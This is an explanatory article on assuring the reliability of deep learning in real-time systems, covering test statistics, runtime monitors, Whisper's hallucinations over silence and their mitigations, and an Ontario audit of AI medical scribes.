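# Robustness and Reliability Assurance of Deep Learning in Real-Time Perception, Speech Recognition and Translation

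## What robustness and reliability assurance mean for real-time deep learning

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, transcribed a remark about a boy and an umbrella and then added that someone had "killed a number of people", although nothing in the recording suggested this. Whisper is a deep neural network, a function with many layers whose numerical settings are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Such networks now transcribe medical consultations, interpret live speech and help to steer cars. Robustness and reliability assurance means trying to establish how often such a network will fail, under what conditions, and whether that is good enough for the job.

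### Learning from examples

A programmer writing anti-lock brake software starts from a requirement, such as easing the brake when a wheel stops turning while the car is still moving, and writes code to meet it. A reviewer can then check the code against the requirement.

A network that finds pedestrians in camera images is instead trained on examples. People label a large collection of images by drawing a box around each object and naming it. The network starts with arbitrary settings, so its first answers are useless. A formula called a loss function combines its errors (missed objects, wrong names, misplaced boxes) into one number. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the settings, of which there may be billions, to reduce this number. The loss seldom reaches zero, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study from the US National Academies,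 which advise the US government on science. Even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee correct answers on the images the network processes on the road.

Nobody in this process writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* that the requirement is usually a statistical target, a score on test examples, rather than the rules used for ordinary software. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), engineers at the Japanese car parts maker DENSO, sketch a more careful target in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*. In their example, 40% of the test images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and each condition has its own target. On fine days the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, and on rainy nights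 85% of each. This is clearly better than a single score, but still much less specific than the brake requirement, because it limits how many pedestrians the model may miss on a rainy night without specifying which ones.

In practice, the training examples serve as the specification, which the National Academies committee considers permanently incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. A network can also learn the wrong cue from its examples. Engineers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was using snow in the background as evidence for a bear. People cannot yet find such errors, or other gaps, by inspecting a large network's internal settings.

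### Terms

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock use the simplest version for cars, in which reliability is 1 − F, where F is the chance of a failure in any one mile. The stated conditions, also called operating conditions, are the weather, roads, accents, noise or languages for which the makers intend the system.

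Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs differ, by accident or by design, from those it was trained or tested on. A system can be reliable without being robust. For example, a detector may be highly reliable on dry summer roads but fail badly in the first snow. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. Because assurance is specific to that use, a result from one hospital or city does not automatically carry over to another.

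Most accidental differences are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee traces it to three causes. The training data may not cover some operating conditions. Engineers may have trained the model on simulated scenes, because real recordings of rare dangers are hard to get, and the simulation differs from the road. Cases that were rare in training may also become common in use, as when a veterans' hospital installs an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital's patients.

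An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In the committee's illustration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a school bus makes the image network AlexNet classify it as an ostrich, although people see no change. Defences have improved, but the committee found that accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark, had not risen much above 70%.

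A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside a model and warns or intervenes when the model's output should not be trusted. A car designed only for daytime motorway driving might have a monitor that checks its satellite position, the light level and whether there is fog. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, describe another design, which records the network's internal activity patterns after training and raises an alarm when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern. Monitors often use machine learning themselves, however, and a learned fog detector will sometimes miss fog. A detector for unfamiliar objects can register only the kinds of difference that the network's internal features capture. Engineers have to test it on novelties they already know about, and they cannot check before release that future novelties will resemble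 them.

### What real time adds

Latency, the delay between an input and the system's response, becomes part of correctness when someone or something acts on the output immediately. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second. If its detector correctly identifies a pedestrian but does so half a second late, the car has travelled 14 metres on old information, and the result for the pedestrian may be the same as if the detector had failed to identify them. Kuwajima and colleagues count execution time, along with accuracy, among the quality measures for a model. Engineers therefore cannot always use a bigger, slower network to improve accuracy.

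The deadline also tends to leave no time for a person to check the output. A doctor can, at least in principle, read a transcript before it enters the patient's record. But a listener following live interpretation has nothing to compare it with, and an automatic braking system acts before anyone can review its decision.

Errors can also accumulate across the stages of a system. Driving systems pass information from perception to planning to control, and a common design for speech translation passes it from a recogniser to a translator to a synthetic voice. If each of three stages is right 98% of the time and fails independently, all three are right about 94% of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). In a conversation of a hundred sentences, about six would go wrong at some stage.

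The 94% figure assumes that the three stages fail independently, and it can be wrong in either direction. If the same burst of noise causes errors in all three stages, those errors overlap, and the end-to-end figure can rise above 94%, up to a ceiling of 98%. A more worrying case is a translator that scores 98% on clean text but receives slightly garbled text from the recogniser. The 98% score no longer applies, and the end-to-end figure can drop well below 94%.

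Shared causes of failure do the most damage where engineers rely on backups. If two sensors each miss 2% of obstacles independently, both will miss the same obstacle once in 2,500 times. If fog blinds both at once, they can both miss it as often as once in 50. An estimate made by multiplying small failure rates is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the failures are independent.

### Averages and rare errors

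Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, of which 100 show people in wheelchairs. A detector that misses all of those people but makes no other errors scores 99%. Training encourages such failures because it lowers the average loss, and the National Academies committee notes that it does so partly by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. Kuwajima and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that worst-case performance matters more than the average for a system that can kill. An average also gives every error the same weight. Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, divides the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words by the number of words the speaker said, so wrongly inserting "killed" counts as much as wrongly inserting "the".

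The National Academies committee contrasts a leading image classifier's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the 97.0% comes from a 2019 network and is measured per photograph, while engineers normally state failure rates like 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. But the two error rates differ by a factor of more than ten million, and a change of units is unlikely to close that gap.

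Failure rates that low are hard to verify by testing because they require so many trials. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which states that with no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A run of 3,000 clean trials supports a rate below 1 in 1,000, because a system that failed more often than that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Supporting a rate below one in a billion would take three billion clean trials.

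Kalra and Paddock applied the same zero-failure calculation to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

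The rule guards against reading no failures as no risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same caution in clinical trials, reliability engineering and safety certification, and adds that the bounds must be adjusted when engineers watch for many kinds of failure at once. The rule is also easy to misuse. Three thousand video frames from one sunny drive are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. The trials must resemble later use, and the system must stay the same, so strictly speaking a retrained network starts again from zero trials. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation, because a safety claim that fails even under those assumptions was overoptimistic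 to begin with. That seems the right way to use the rule, since it can refute a claim more easily than it can establish one.

### The argument for urgency

By 2018, software engineers were arguing for new assurance methods. Ma and colleagues collected 223 papers on the quality, security and interpretation of deep learning. They argued that established quality assurance methods could not be applied directly, because those methods assume that a person wrote the program's logic. They also observed that new attacks and defenses were appearing almost monthly, and saw a chance to build better foundations "before deep learning is widely deployed in critical systems". A couple of months later, Kuwajima and colleagues began with fatal accidents involving experimental automated vehicles and found no widely accepted framework for assuring the quality of such systems. They doubted that better models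 alone would be enough, since accuracy gets harder to improve as it nears 100%, and recommended surrounding the model with rule-based safeguards and diverse backups.

In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) tested their expectation that research on safety lagged behind research on use. Among 140 papers from 2015 to 2020, they found 38 on putting machine learning into safety-critical systems and 36 on the safety of systems that contain it. But of two transport conferences, one had published nothing on the safety question in six years and the other only a couple of papers. The evidence for a general rush is therefore weak, but the evidence for a rush in road vehicles is rather strong, at least in those venues.

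The National Academies released their report on October 22, 2025, after the opportunity that Ma and colleagues had hoped to use had passed. The committee describes systems already in public use without assurance of the properties that would keep people safe. Its central finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and its main recommendation is a new engineering discipline that draws on both. Designers should assume that the learned component will make mistakes and build the system to tolerate them, for example with radar and lidar (laser ranging) that still work when the camera fails. They should divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, with a separate team collecting the test data. A model's stated confidence should match its accuracy, so that predictions made with 99% confidence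 are correct 99% of the time.

Beyond design, the National Academies committee asks for new standards and regulations, realistic test grounds and simulations, graduate courses, and independent analysis of incidents and near misses, followed by compulsory upgrades. It also lists ten research gaps, from tools for specifying training data to ways to evaluate whole systems over their working lives.

The committee sets out an agenda but does not show that carrying it out would reach one failure in a billion. Its study covers only machines that act physically, such as vehicles, surgical robots and power grids, so speech recognition and translation mostly fall outside it, although a false sentence in a medical record can also injure a patient. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the product of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, comes closer to this problem. It states that safety for clinicians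 who receive treatment recommendations matters no less than in robotics but is harder to define.

### Compared with what?

A critic could reply that these systems should be compared with the people who do the job now, or with having nobody do it, rather than with a one-in-a-billion standard. Human drivers were involved in 32,719 deaths in the United States in 2013. At 25 miles per hour, their fatality rate is roughly 270 per billion hours, so human driving would not meet the standard either. A patient who shares no language with the nurse on a night shift may have to choose between a translation app and gestures. Demanding near-perfection from the machine could leave both the driver and the patient worse off.

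The National Academies committee accepts much of this objection. It defines safety as risk below a socially tolerable level, not zero risk, and warns that setting the level too low can stifle innovation. The objection seems correct about benchmarks, but the evidence is still hard to gather. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a car has a lower death rate than human drivers requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The right benchmark also depends on what the machine replaces. A translation app used where no interpreter would be available can meet a lower standard than one that replaces a trained interpreter. Equal averages can also hide different risks, because a fault in a network is present in every car that runs it, unlike a fault in a single human driver.

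Evidence for such comparisons comes in four kinds. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and counts the errors, and its results apply to other inputs only to the extent that they resemble the chosen ones. Proof, or formal verification, establishes mathematically that a model meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, but at the end of 2024 the National Academies committee found that its methods could handle only models orders of magnitude smaller than leading perception models. Runtime monitoring uses a separate check on the model while it runs, on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong. Field evidence is the record of a system in actual use, so it can be collected only when the public is already exposed to the risk. Developers can combine all four in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use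 in a stated setting.

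## Whisper: a speech recogniser that writes words over silence

Whisper, the recogniser that added killings to the umbrella story, is a family of freely downloadable models that OpenAI first released in September 2022. Newer recognisers are more accurate, but Whisper is still very widely used. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of its large-v3 version, against 568,000 for the nearest open rival, and attributes the difference mainly to Whisper's coverage of 99 languages. Whisper transcribes clear speech very well. Its best-known fault is hallucination, which is fluent output with no basis in the input, and this happens most when nobody is speaking. More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described such hallucinations to the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024).

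### How Whisper turns sound into text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper's design. Software first cuts a recording into 30-second windows and pads any shorter piece to full length. It then converts each window into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. The chart has 80 frequency bands and one column for every 10 milliseconds, or 3,000 columns per window. The first half of the network, the encoder, condenses these columns into 1,500 lists of numbers that describe the sound.

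The second half, the decoder, produces the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the encoder's output and on the tokens already chosen. In the simplest setting, the software takes the most probable token, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again, until the token that comes out is a marker for the end of the transcript. If H is the encoder's output and y₁ to y_N are the tokens, the probability of a whole transcript is

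P(y₁ … y_N | H) = P(y₁ | H) × P(y₂ | y₁, H) × … × P(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, H)

Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". It is a language model because each factor depends on the earlier tokens, which usually help. For example, after "the patient has high blood", "pressure" is a good guess even if a cough covers the word.

When the window contains only the hum of a fridge, H doesn't point to any particular word, so word patterns in the training text largely determine the output. Once the decoder has produced "thank", "you" is very likely to follow, whatever the microphone picked up. Each further word then builds on words that nobody spoke. Zolkepli gives this explanation and adds that the decoder is worst at stopping.

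These errors come from the training data, 680,000 hours of audio that OpenAI collected from the internet with transcripts. Many web transcripts name the speaker, and during development Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper was inserting plausible but nearly always wrong speaker names as a result. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without names stopped this, but the stock phrases from online video remained.

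OpenAI included windows without speech in Whisper's training data and trained the decoder to predict a special no-speech marker for them. The standard software drops a window only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the chosen tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability under about 37%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucinated text often passes both checks because it has a low no-speech probability and high token probabilities.

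They also found that the decoder may not be the only cause of the invented text. A simple classifier that read only the encoder's output could predict fairly well which noise clips would lead to invented text, scoring roughly 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the encoder's output for these clips already differs before the decoder has produced a word.

### Word error rate, and where it breaks down

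Word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words spoken. Koenecke and colleagues tested a clip of six words, "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper returned "Take the bread and add butter", and then "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The two substitutions in the first sentence alone would give a rate of 2/6, or 33%. The invented sentence adds nine insertions, raising the rate to (2 + 0 + 9) / 6, or 183%. The rate can exceed 100% because nothing limits the number of insertions.

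The nine invented words are obvious from the word error rate on a six-word clip, but in a consultation of 1,500 words they would add only 0.6 percentage points. In *HALAS*, a hand-labelled collection of recognisers' errors, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) found hallucinations in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%. Koenecke and colleagues note that someone who reads "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but a well-formed invented sentence gives the reader no such clue.

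If nobody speaks and Whisper writes "thank you", S and D are 0, I is 2 and N is 0, so the word error rate is 2/0, which is undefined. A correct blank transcript gives 0/0, which is also undefined, so the rate cannot distinguish a correct transcript from a wrong one on a silent clip. Pooling many clips before dividing does produce a number, but the silent clips add nothing to the denominator, and speech test sets tend to leave them out.

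To measure hallucination, researchers run recognisers on audio without speech and report the share of clips that produce text. These rates are hard to compare because some studies count any output, even a lone full stop, while others count only words. Studies also apply Whisper's own filter differently. On UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise, Aparin and colleagues report that large-v3 hallucinated on 96% of clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76%. The second study discarded text based on the no-speech probability alone, without also requiring low confidence in the words, which probably explains much of the gap. A hallucination rate depends on the settings and the clips as well as the model, so it is a mistake to quote one as a property of the model alone.

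### About 1% of interview clips

Koenecke and colleagues made the first large independent measurement of Whisper's invented text. They used nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's service in April and May 2023. Invented passages tended to change between runs, while transcripts of real speech stayed much the same. The researchers therefore looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and checked these by hand.

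They confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount for these recordings, because the method misses any invented text that was identical in both transcriptions. They judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. Some added violence or sexual content, some invented names, relationships or illnesses, and some imitated an authority, for example by directing the reader to a website. The transcript of one Cinderella retelling ended with the invented line "Thank you for watching!"

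Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of clips from other speakers. The researchers suspected that pauses were responsible, since 41% of the average aphasic speaker's clip contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. A regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics also linked pauses to hallucinations. Within each group, though, clips with and without hallucinations differed little in their share of silence. Among speakers with aphasia, the averages were 42.4% and 40.6%, so although pauses raise the risk, they are a poor predictor of which clips will produce hallucinations.

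When the researchers reran the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Most of the 187 had failed in both spring runs, so chance alone cannot explain the drop. The team also ran the clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found nothing comparable, and concluded that hallucination was at that time specific to OpenAI. The test could not support so broad a conclusion, because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed and would have missed any hallucinations the other services produced on different audio.

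### Recordings with no speech at all

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on 301,317 files that contained no speech, only machinery, animals, weather, artificial noise or silence. The model wrote words for 40.3% of them. A small set of phrases made up most of the output, with "thank you" accounting for a quarter and "thanks for watching" for another tenth. Credits to volunteer subtitlers appeared less often, and are an obvious trace of the video transcripts used in training.

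The hallucination rate depended heavily on clip length. The same researchers cut or repeated 200 of the sounds to fixed lengths, and Whisper hallucinated on 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. They also took 80 speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noise before the speech, after it, or both. One-second noises caused detectable hallucinations in 0.3% of cases, and thirty-second noises in 44.5%. They suspect that running past the 30-second window is part of the cause. This is a problem for live systems, because a microphone left open between speakers records this kind of audio.

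Zolkepli, who works at the Malaysian company Scicom, published a broader test in September 2026. It uses three sets of clips for which the correct transcript is empty: 42 clips of room tone (the faint background noise of a quiet room), 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds whose labels rule out a voice. Large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of the room-tone clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of the other sounds. Counting any output, even a lone full stop, large-v3 and two other OpenAI versions, large-v2 and the faster large-v3-turbo, wrote something on all 1,810 clips.

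The room-tone set has only 42 clips, so each clip is worth 2.4 percentage points. A rate of 61.9% means 26 clips, with a standard 95% interval of about 47% to 75%. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the clips are a grid of six noise levels and seven durations, not a sample from real rooms. By the rule of three, a model that produces output on all 42 clips could still correctly stay blank up to 7% of the time. The result establishes that the fault is common on quiet audio but is too coarse to rank two similar models. The set of other sounds is better evidence, though the music set is a little doubtful because some tracks may include singing.

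Zolkepli's second measurement explains much of why the same family of models failed on 1.4% of clips in one study and 61.9% in another. He ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several public collections and counted two kinds of failure that need no human judge: a token repeated six or more times in a row, and words written where a separate detector found no voice. The model failed on 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unsegmented YouTube audio. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, as well as podcasts, but its makers had cut the recordings down to the parts with speech, and the model failed on 0.41% of its clips.

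The difference is more than a hundredfold with the same recogniser. AudioSet is also noisier, so the cutting may not account for all of it. Still, a developer who tests on an ordinary speech collection will find the fault negligible, even though it will matter to customers who leave a microphone running in an empty room.

### Whether the fault is Whisper's alone

HALAS provides the best evidence of hallucination in recordings of real speech. Barański and colleagues ran seven recognisers on company earnings calls, selected the clips on which the transcripts disagreed most, and paid annotators to mark any words with no phonetic match in the audio. All seven recognisers hallucinated on the resulting 3,611 clips. Whisper large-v2 had the highest rate, at 43.8%, while NVIDIA's Canary (33.6%) and Parakeet (33.7%) did worse than Whisper large-v3 (23.8%). Because the annotators discarded clips without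 speech, the results show that recognisers also hallucinate while people are talking. The clips were chosen to be hard, so these rates do not estimate how often hallucination occurs in everyday use.

CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper retrained to transcribe speech verbatim, had the lowest rate, at 21.4%. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) had reported no harmful hallucinations on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues identified, although the model got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. The model evidently still had the fault despite passing this test, which was built from an older model's failures.

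In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several newer systems on 1,000 difficult noise clips without speech. (The title refers to whispered speech, and their system is unrelated to OpenAI's Whisper.) Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text on 25.2% of the clips and Fun-ASR on 29.3%. The researchers' own model, which estimates how unreliable the sound is and passes that estimate to its decoder, produced text on 4.5%. They built both the test and the model that did best, and they give no figure for OpenAI's Whisper on these clips, so the results do not show whether the newer systems have improved on it. The results do show that the newer systems also hallucinate, so the claim that hallucination was specific to OpenAI, if it was ever right, no longer holds.

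### Filters and internal corrections

The most direct remedy is a voice-activity detector, a separate model that finds the parts of a recording that contain speech so that Whisper receives only those. When Barański and colleagues surrounded speech with noise in a 2025 study, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%. The Silero detector reduced it to 8.0%, but the WebRTC detector reduced it only to 68.3%.

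Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared several remedies for large-v3 on the same material. The second column below averages results across three collections of non-speech sounds. The last two columns use LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook readings, to show how much each remedy harms performance on speech.

| Remedy | Non-speech clips that produce text | Word error rate on clear speech | Speech clips wrongly rejected |
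|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's default filter | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Stricter no-speech threshold | 46.0% | 4.2% | 0.08% |
| Phrase blocklist | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Voice-activity detector | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Internal correction, when silence seems likely | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Internal correction, always on | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

The detector looks like the best option here, since it removes most of the invented text and even improves accuracy on speech. But the speech came from audiobook readers, who speak clearly into good microphones. A detector that keeps all their sentences might still cut a faint or slurred one, and someone reading the transcript would be unlikely to notice the omission. A detector also cannot help with words that a recogniser invents in the middle of real speech, as in the earnings calls.

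Confidence thresholds take little computation but detect hallucinations poorly. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, trained a classifier on the three scores to which Whisper applies its thresholds. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught, was 23.6%. Zolkepli also reports that vLLM, a program that companies use to run such models at scale, does not offer Whisper's thresholds.

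A blocklist deletes known hallucinated phrases after transcription. Because people do say "thank you", Barański and colleagues kept common English expressions off their list, so it omits the most frequent hallucination. Together with a step that removes repeated text, the list still reduced the word error rate in the padded-speech test from 104.8% to 17.1%, and adding the Silero detector reduced it to 6.5%. They also report that no detected hallucinations remained after filtering, but this was inevitable because they counted only repeated text and listed phrases, both of which the filter deletes. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made a list from one sound collection and tested it more widely, and the table above shows that it helped only slightly.

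The internal correction in the table works on the decoder's state, the long list of numbers h that one of its layers passes to the next. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala recorded h for noise clips that produced text and for noise clips that correctly produced none. They then found the few directions in which the two groups differed most and subtracted the part of h that lies along them:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

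The rows of B are the chosen directions (four for large-v3), and α sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting this part raises the no-speech probability on noise, so Whisper's ordinary threshold discards more of the false text. The gentler version first runs Whisper unchanged and applies the correction only if the no-speech probability is at least 5%. It loses much less real speech, but the clips it corrects need a second pass through the decoder, which adds delay in live use.

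Aparin and colleagues adjusted the encoder instead. Their strongest setting for large-v3 cut the hallucination rate on 26,963 non-speech clips from 86.9% to 27.3%. The word error rate on clear English speech rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. On one Chinese test set, however, the share of wrong characters rose from 9.3% to 59.9%, which makes the setting useless for Chinese. Testing only in English would not have revealed this problem. The researchers think the tool they used to find the adjustments was trained without any Chinese speech.

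A detector can also flag likely hallucinations without changing the transcript. Jasiński and colleagues trained one to identify them from the decoder's states as Whisper transcribed the HALAS clips. Without access to the correct text, it caught 66.7% of the hallucinations, and 58.1% of its flags were correct. The flags could help a person decide which passages to replay, but the detector missed a third of the hallucinations, so unflagged passages can't be assumed correct. All three types of detector in the study missed the same 12% of the hallucinations, nearly all of them single small words such as "was".

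### Training a model to stay quiet

Instead of adding filters, a developer can train the model further on noise and music paired with empty transcripts. The Malaysian company Mesolitica included such audio when it adapted Whisper to Malay. Of the models Zolkepli tested, Mesolitica's Malaysian-turbo-v3 wrote words over non-speech audio by far the least often. It did so on 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of the other non-speech sounds.

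Zolkepli then tested whether each model could transcribe the phrases that Whisper tends to invent when they were actually spoken, using synthesised speech in 83 languages. Malaysian-turbo-v3 recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, his baseline, and 68.0% for large-v3-turbo, the version Mesolitica started from. On clips of repeated speech, Malaysian-turbo-v3 wrote nothing 58.0% of the time. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence. A test that used only non-speech audio would rank it first, and would give a perfect score to a model that never wrote anything.

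Part of the damage may instead come from Mesolitica specialising the model in Malay, since most of the test phrases are in other languages. Its other model, Malaysian-v2, recovered even fewer phrases (31.3%), although it wrote words over far more of the non-speech sounds (76.0%). That looks more like a loss of ability in other languages than excessive caution.

Zolkepli's controlled experiment is therefore more convincing than the comparison between finished models. He trained large-v3 further in 33 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair used the same settings and the same mixture of ordinary speech and blank-labelled audio, but one also included 22,845 clips of a synthetic voice saying the phrases that Whisper invents. In every run without these spoken examples, phrase recovery fell from 69.8% to about 60% or lower. Among these, the run that wrote the least over audio without speech recovered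 only 29.2%. Adding the spoken examples raised recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs and reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31.

The best run wrote words on one of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On the real recordings without speech, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. The 99.9% figure is inflated, because Zolkepli had gathered these recordings largely by running large-v3 and keeping its failures. He also chose the best run after seeing how all 66 scored on the benchmark, and the test phrases came from the same kinds of synthetic voice as the training phrases, as he partly acknowledges. The improvement seems real, since it holds across nearly all the pairs, but its size on new recordings is less certain.

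The best run also transcribed speech less accurately than the original model. Its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398. All the retrained models did worse than the original on that multilingual test.

### Recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts

Human transcripts are expensive, so developers often have Whisper transcribe a large amount of audio and train a new model on the result. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes a smaller, faster model made this way. OpenAI also used this method for Whisper large-v3. According to the model card, large-v2 transcribed four million of the five million hours of training audio.

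Any sentence the older model invents can then become a "correct" answer in the newer model's training data. Developers try to filter these sentences out. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of 950,000 hours of speech in EU languages, flagged nonsensical passages in its Whisper transcripts, including long strings of "Amen". NVIDIA also ran a hallucination filter on Granary, the collection it used to train later versions of Canary and Parakeet.

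Zolkepli argues that this cleaning removes examples of the fault from the training data without correcting the behaviour. If a filter deletes every clip on which Whisper wrote "thank you for watching" over music, the new model never sees that music paired with the correct, empty transcript. It learns from the cases Whisper got right, nearly all of them speech, and has no examples of when to write nothing. Keeping the clip with an empty transcript would teach the model more than deleting it. NVIDIA did add non-speech audio when it trained a later Canary model, which should help, although the experience with the Malay models is a reason to check how this affects the transcription of real speech.

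The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not run his benchmark on Distil-Whisper, Canary or Parakeet, so he has not measured how much of the fault they inherit. The closest thing to a test is large-v3, which learned mostly from large-v2's transcripts. It wrote words on 89.9% of the non-speech sounds, compared with 98.8% for large-v2, and hallucinated on 23.8% of the HALAS clips, compared with 43.8%. Training on a faulty model's transcripts did not make large-v3 worse on either test, but it still had most of the fault on non-speech audio.

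## The Ontario audit of AI note-takers for doctors

An AI note-taker, or AI scribe, records a consultation, transcribes it with a speech recogniser and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a clinical note. The doctor should correct this draft before it enters the patient's record. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published by the Auditor General of Ontario on May 12, 2026, found errors in test notes from all 20 vendors that the province had approved to supply its doctors. It also describes, criterion by criterion, how the province approved them.

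### From conversation to note

Errors can enter at every stage. The speech recogniser may mishear a word. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, was transcribed as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. The software may also attribute words to the wrong speaker. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had seen drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's.

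The language model can then drop a symptom, add a finding or change the status of a remark. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that a patient's hypothetical statement may turn into a confirmed diagnosis. The model also takes on earlier errors, including any sentence the recogniser invented during silence and, as *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found, many of an interpreter's mistakes. Word error rate is little help in measuring these errors because a good summary leaves out most of the words, so someone has to judge which omissions matter.

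### How Ontario approved 20 vendors

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition with advice from two health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. Doctors may buy products that are not on the resulting list, but in practice the list served as a form of assurance. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who also research health technology, point out in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that physicians had been assured the approved products met provincial requirements.

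In the first stage, vendors attested that their products met mandatory requirements, such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. Those that did needed 371 of 530 points in the second stage. To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors processed them offline and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from the two health bodies then assessed the notes.

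Nine of the 20 approved vendors submitted notes with fabricated content, such as a blood test nobody had ordered or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, including six that missed them in both. The scoring allowed vendors to be approved despite these errors.

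| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, without bias | 120 | 83 |
| System security, including outside audits | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
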